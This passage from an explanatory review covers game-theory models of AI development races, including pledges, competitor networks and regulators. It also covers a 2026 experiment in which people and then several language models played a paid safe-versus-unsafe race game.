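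The more serious objection is that the pledge leaves alone developers who do not sign, which is harmless in the model because their setbacks hurt nobody else. If a setback harmed outsiders as much as the developer, safe work would be best for developers and outsiders combined above p_r = 0.17, but the pledge would not make safe work spread until p_r = 0.33. Between those values, a voluntary scheme would leave developers free to endanger other people. Pledges may be a good way to organise cooperation among developers, but they cannot replace mandatory rules where accidents have many outside victims.

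It is also unclear how well pledges would work with more than two competitors, a question Han and colleagues leave to future research. If the pledge had to be unanimous, one refusal among five developers would release the other four from it, and all five would work unsafely.

### Networks of competitors

In the models so far, every developer races against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2022), instead places developers on networks where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, and the only strategies are AS and AU.

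| Network | Developers | Rivals per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 100 | 99 |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 |
| Scale-free | 1,000 | 4 on average, but far more for a few |

In a scale-free network, most developers have few links and a small number of hubs have many. The team built some of these networks by having new developers link preferentially to well-connected ones. They built others to contain many triangles, in which two rivals of the same developer also compete with each other. They set β to 1 and averaged 25 runs on each of ten networks of each kind.

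The lattice gave almost the same results as the well-mixed population, so limiting the number of rivals made little difference by itself. Scale-free networks reduced unsafe conduct in much of the dilemma zone, especially when they had many triangles, but did not eliminate it. They helped little where the risk was near the zone's lower limit. In long races they encouraged unsafe conduct where it gave the highest payoff, but sometimes also where it did not.

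Judging by the payoffs, hubs seem to matter because being copied hurts an unsafe hub and helps a safe one. In a short race with p_r = 0.6, an unsafe hub with 50 safe rivals earns about 3,000 in total, so the rivals copy it. Its earnings then fall to about 1,500. A safe hub whose 50 rivals have copied it earns about 2,550.

This advantage depends on developers comparing total earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, scale-free networks behaved much like the others. In the main version, a hub can look successful only because it competes in more markets. With totals in the thousands and β at 1, its neighbours are almost certain to copy it, whereas a company that looked at a competitor's profit per product might not.

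The team also tested the effect of turning a few developers into "zealots", who stay safe whatever their payoff, starting with the best-connected developers, or hubs. In a short race with p_r = 0.5, unsafe conduct fell sharply once the hubs were zealots, and converting moderately connected developers added less. At p_r = 0.1, where the payoff from unsafe conduct is highest, the decline was much more gradual. Regulating hubs first could therefore be a sensible policy when the risk is uncertain. In a well-mixed population, turning 10 percent of developers into zealots had very little effect.

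Zealots had a stronger effect in long races. A single zealot (0.1 percent of the population) placed at the largest hub was enough to make every developer choose safe work in most runs. This happened even at p_r = 0.1, where developers would have earned more from unsafe work.

Turning a real hub into a zealot would be difficult, since a regulator would have to keep it developing safely while unsafe rivals took its prizes. The approach also needs a network with pronounced hubs. A few leading AI companies that all compete with one another are more like the well-mixed population, so the results seem more relevant to the wider software industry than to a race for general AI. The results also don't show whether sanctions or pledges would work better on such networks. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, listed that combination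 as future work.

### Regulators, users and the media

The institution in the pledge model punishes cheats automatically, but a real regulator needs a reason to look for them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the DSAIR race. AI companies must hire these regulators, which choose whether to invest in good detection. If the government paid them only for catching unsafe companies, companies would behave safely whenever they saw that a regulator was competent. That regulator would then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have caught. This requires the government to recognise what they missed, and overly generous payments can bring back over-regulation.

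Later models by overlapping groups of authors include the harm to users that DSAIR omits, but their developers do not compete for a prize. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), regulators gain from enforcing the rules only if governments reward them for it or users withhold trust from products with poorly performing regulators. Users' caution is effective only if enforcement is cheap enough. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues found that media reports can also push developers towards safety if they are accurate and neither the reports nor safe development cost too much. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as checking a developer less often. In that model, products are safe and widely used only if penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and checks are cheap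 enough for users to keep making some. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues still list as an open question when users' trust would slow a risky race and when it would accelerate one.

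## What happened when people and language models played the race

The results so far follow from payoffs and copying rules that modellers chose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and DSAIR co-creator The Anh Han had people play a version of the race for money. A second team then gave the same game to language models.

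### The game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time. SAFE moved a player forward one step, and UNSAFE moved them one and a half. The payoffs for each round were the same as in DSAIR without detection. Two safe players received 1 unit each, two unsafe players received 2 each, and in a mixed pair the unsafe player received 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

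Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Winners and those who tied then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds they had played UNSAFE multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who finished behind faced no such risk, however often they had played UNSAFE.

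In DSAIR, an unsafe developer reaches the prize sooner. In the experiment, speed affected who won but not when the race ended, and players kept their total winnings, so two unsafe players gained nothing on the prize by hurrying. Over nine rounds, two always-safe (AS) players can expect 59 units each, and two always-unsafe (AU) players 68 × (1 − p_r) each, where p_r is the maximum risk. A safe pair can therefore expect to earn more than an unsafe pair once p_r exceeds about 13 percent, compared with 33 percent under DSAIR's per-round accounting. By the same totals, AS risk-dominates AU when p_r exceeds about 66 percent.

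That puts the 60 percent group in the dilemma zone and the 90 percent group in the compliance zone. If DSAIR's reasoning applied to people, unsafe play should have been more common in the 60 percent group, although the difference might not have been large because 60 percent is close to the boundary.

### What people did

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round onwards.

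Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but participants chose UNSAFE about equally often, 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent risk and 55.8 percent at 60. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a real difference of several percentage points, but a large one is unlikely.

The other registered predictions were about attitudes to risk. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play UNSAFE.

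After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group, which chose UNSAFE 64.0 percent of the time. The difference is in the expected direction and just reaches statistical significance. But they ran the groups on different dates, and 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, against 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

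The findings that the paper's title refers to come from exploratory analyses, which its authors chose after the registered predictions failed. These analyses used a logistic regression, in which each coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds of choosing UNSAFE. The table gives results from the fullest version of the regression.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | p-value | Odds of UNSAFE |
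|---|---|---|---|
| Rival played UNSAFE last round | 0.607 | 0.002 | up 83% |
| Each step ahead, after both played SAFE | −0.296 | 0.048 | down 26% |
| Player opened the race with UNSAFE | 0.217 | below 0.1 | up 24% |

The response to the rival is the most convincing of these. For a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either action, it raises the chance of UNSAFE from 50 to 65 percent. But its estimated size depends on the method, and the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057). That regression allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, so a pair in which both players choose UNSAFE for the whole race adds little to the estimate of copying.

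The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players chose SAFE in the previous round. When the player chose UNSAFE and the rival chose SAFE, the same regression implies a coefficient of about +0.17, so players further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose UNSAFE again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no significant effect of position.

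Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the effect to a fear of falling behind, but the payoffs alone could explain it. In each round, UNSAFE earns 1.4 units more than SAFE whatever the rival does, and a player who finishes behind loses nothing to the risk. A player who expects to lose should therefore choose UNSAFE. A real company that is losing a race is not protected in this way, because its shortcuts can still cause an accident.

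### The four-strategy model

Many participants opened with UNSAFE and then responded to their rival. None of DSAIR's three strategies does both, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth, "conditionally antisocial safe" (CAS), which starts with UNSAFE and then copies the rival's last move.

Against AS, CAS plays UNSAFE once and SAFE from then on, so it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one unsafe round carries a 10 percent chance of a setback, so CAS can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for a player who stays safe. All-safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. The same strategy should work in DSAIR, where the risk also grows with the share of unsafe rounds and the prize goes to whoever finishes first. DSAIR's compliance zone may be partly due to the model having no strategy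 that plays UNSAFE in only a few rounds.

When imitation closely follows success, the four-strategy model favours AU at 10 percent risk, CAS at 60 and CS at 90. CS does well at 90 percent because its safe opening leaves it half a step behind an unsafe rival for the rest of the race, so it never wins and therefore never faces the setback. It collects about 16.6 units, while two AU players racing each other can expect 6.8 each. This advantage would disappear if losers bore the risk of their own shortcuts.

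According to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), the model with these settings predicts that 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent of choices will be UNSAFE at the three risk levels. People's choices were far from these figures. To match people's choices, Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower the strength of selection, β, from 2 to 0.01 and have players try a random strategy 5 percent of the time. At that β, a player copies someone who earned 10 units more only 52.5 percent of the time, barely above chance.

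The good fit is unimpressive with so much noise. If all four strategies were equally common, about half of all choices would be UNSAFE, and the observed rates were between 56 and 64 percent. Almost any model with these strategies would come close to the observed rates if its players paid little attention to payoffs.

The experiment also couldn't test imitation as DSAIR uses it. Each participant played one race against one rival, so nobody could see which strategies had earned most across the population and switch to them. Participants did react to their rival within a race, which supports including conditional strategies in the model but isn't evidence about which strategy would take over in the long run.

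DSAIR's most distinctive claims, about race length and speed, also remain untested, because every group had the same rule for ending the race and the same speed-up of 1.5. No group raced without a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much unsafe play came from competition. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this last limit, and add that their game is short and includes only private risk. They also caution that their exploratory results are associations, since a player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, not just the previous round.

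### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported how language models played the game. Each of seven models played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. Before each choice, the model received a description of the race's current state and the previous round's moves. The software calculated progress, payoffs and setbacks.

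Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that rate, at 54 percent. GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) chose it less often, and three Gemini models chose it more often, at rates from 73 to 83 percent.

Pham and colleagues also give rates over whole races for five of the models, with 20 players at each risk level. The human figures in this table leave out the first round.

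| UNSAFE choices (%) | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | 64.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 60% risk | 55.8 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
| 90% risk | 56.4 | 69.9 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing UNSAFE almost always at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Its overall UNSAFE rate of a third implies that it almost never chose UNSAFE at 60 percent either. This policy gives a pair of players the highest payoff at each risk level. But Opus was playing a copy of itself that followed the same policy, so the result doesn't show how it would play against a rival that kept choosing UNSAFE.

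Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group 760 human and model players by how similar their sequences of play were over the first five rounds. It found eleven patterns and left 13 percent of players ungrouped. People appeared in all eleven patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

This finding is the basis for the title's claim that humans are more diverse. It is less surprising than it sounds, because the human sample contains 340 different people, whereas each model's sample contains one system answering similar prompts repeatedly. It would be fairer to compare one model with one person who plays many races, or a population of different models with a population of people. Together, the seven models covered a wide range of behaviour.

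The models also responded to different information. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to predict each group's next move and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of that reliance for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. For two of the Gemini models, the level of risk mattered most. These shares should be read cautiously because the classifier predicted human choices only slightly better than chance.

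It is unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check this before interpreting a model's choices, but their detailed check covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The larger models may well do better, but without the same check nobody can tell whether GPT-5-nano's caution was a judgement about risk or a reaction to the word "unsafe".

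Pham and colleagues told some models how much appetite for risk their company's executive had, on a scale of six levels. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, appetite for risk, measured by their choice of gamble, had almost no correlation with unsafe play (r = −0.015). A person's choice of gamble reveals an existing attitude, while the model's persona is closer to an order, so the two measures are not equivalent.

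For races with three to five companies, the team used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, in 180 races.

| UNSAFE choices (%) | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 companies | 16.2 | 83.7 |
| 4 companies | 26.8 | 87.0 |
| 5 companies | 21.9 | 84.0 |

DSAIR predicts that safety will become harder to sustain as competitors are added, but neither language model became steadily less safe. This is a weak test of the prediction because there were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk and group size, and the prompts grew longer as companies were added. As in DSAIR, the total income shared in each round also stayed the same regardless of the number of companies.

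GPT-5-nano showed something like the falling-behind effect in these races. It chose UNSAFE 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With the most risk-seeking personas, the pattern reversed, and it chose UNSAFE 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because unsafe players move faster and so are more likely to be in the lead. The same problem makes it harder to tell from the human data how position affects players' choices.

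### From players to developers

The human participants risked very little. The prize was worth £2, and at worst they would lose what they had won in a task of a few minutes. People who ignore a 90 percent chance of that loss may still take a 90 percent chance of bankruptcy seriously. The lack of difference in their behaviour between 60 and 90 percent risk is therefore weak evidence that companies would ignore such a difference. Companies also have boards, lawyers and regulators, and they usually meet the same competitors again.

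Whether ordinary people decide as leaders do is a separate question. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 cases. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the broad result but found that most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group. Among the 28 treatments that did clearly affect the public, the effects on the two groups differed in 43 percent. This figure probably exaggerates the difference, because selecting treatments that worked on one group makes a gap more likely. Still, Kertzer's result offers limited reassurance about a race between companies, which none of this work studied.

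Role-play with specialists is closer to the real setting but much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. In at least ten sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance. Races usually emerged, and teams playing companies tended to stress safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. These findings are the impressions of the three facilitators, who had helped design the game and ruled on the players' moves, so they may partly reflect what the facilitators expected to see.

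The gap between what companies told governments and what they did affects how the most robust human finding applies to real developers. In the experiment, each player saw the rival's last move and could copy it, but real developers often have to guess how careful their competitors are. A company that suspects its rival of taking shortcuts might take some itself, even if the rival is being safe. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency, monitoring and credible commitments as remedies. If developers respond to each other as the participants did, transparency should help when rivals are working safely but could spread shortcuts when they are not.

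The experiment is less informative about states. In Intelligence Rising, espionage was widespread, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. A losing player in DSAIR or the experiment has no comparable option and can only collect a smaller payoff.

Language models are even less reliable stand-ins for leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared earlier models with human experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, and the results depended on which model the researchers used. Results in the race experiment, which used newer models, also depended on the model, so a researcher could get a cautious or a reckless "company" by choosing a different model.

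The language model results would matter more directly if companies or governments let language models advise them or act for them in a race. The choice of model and the wording of its instructions could then affect safety as much as the risk itself.
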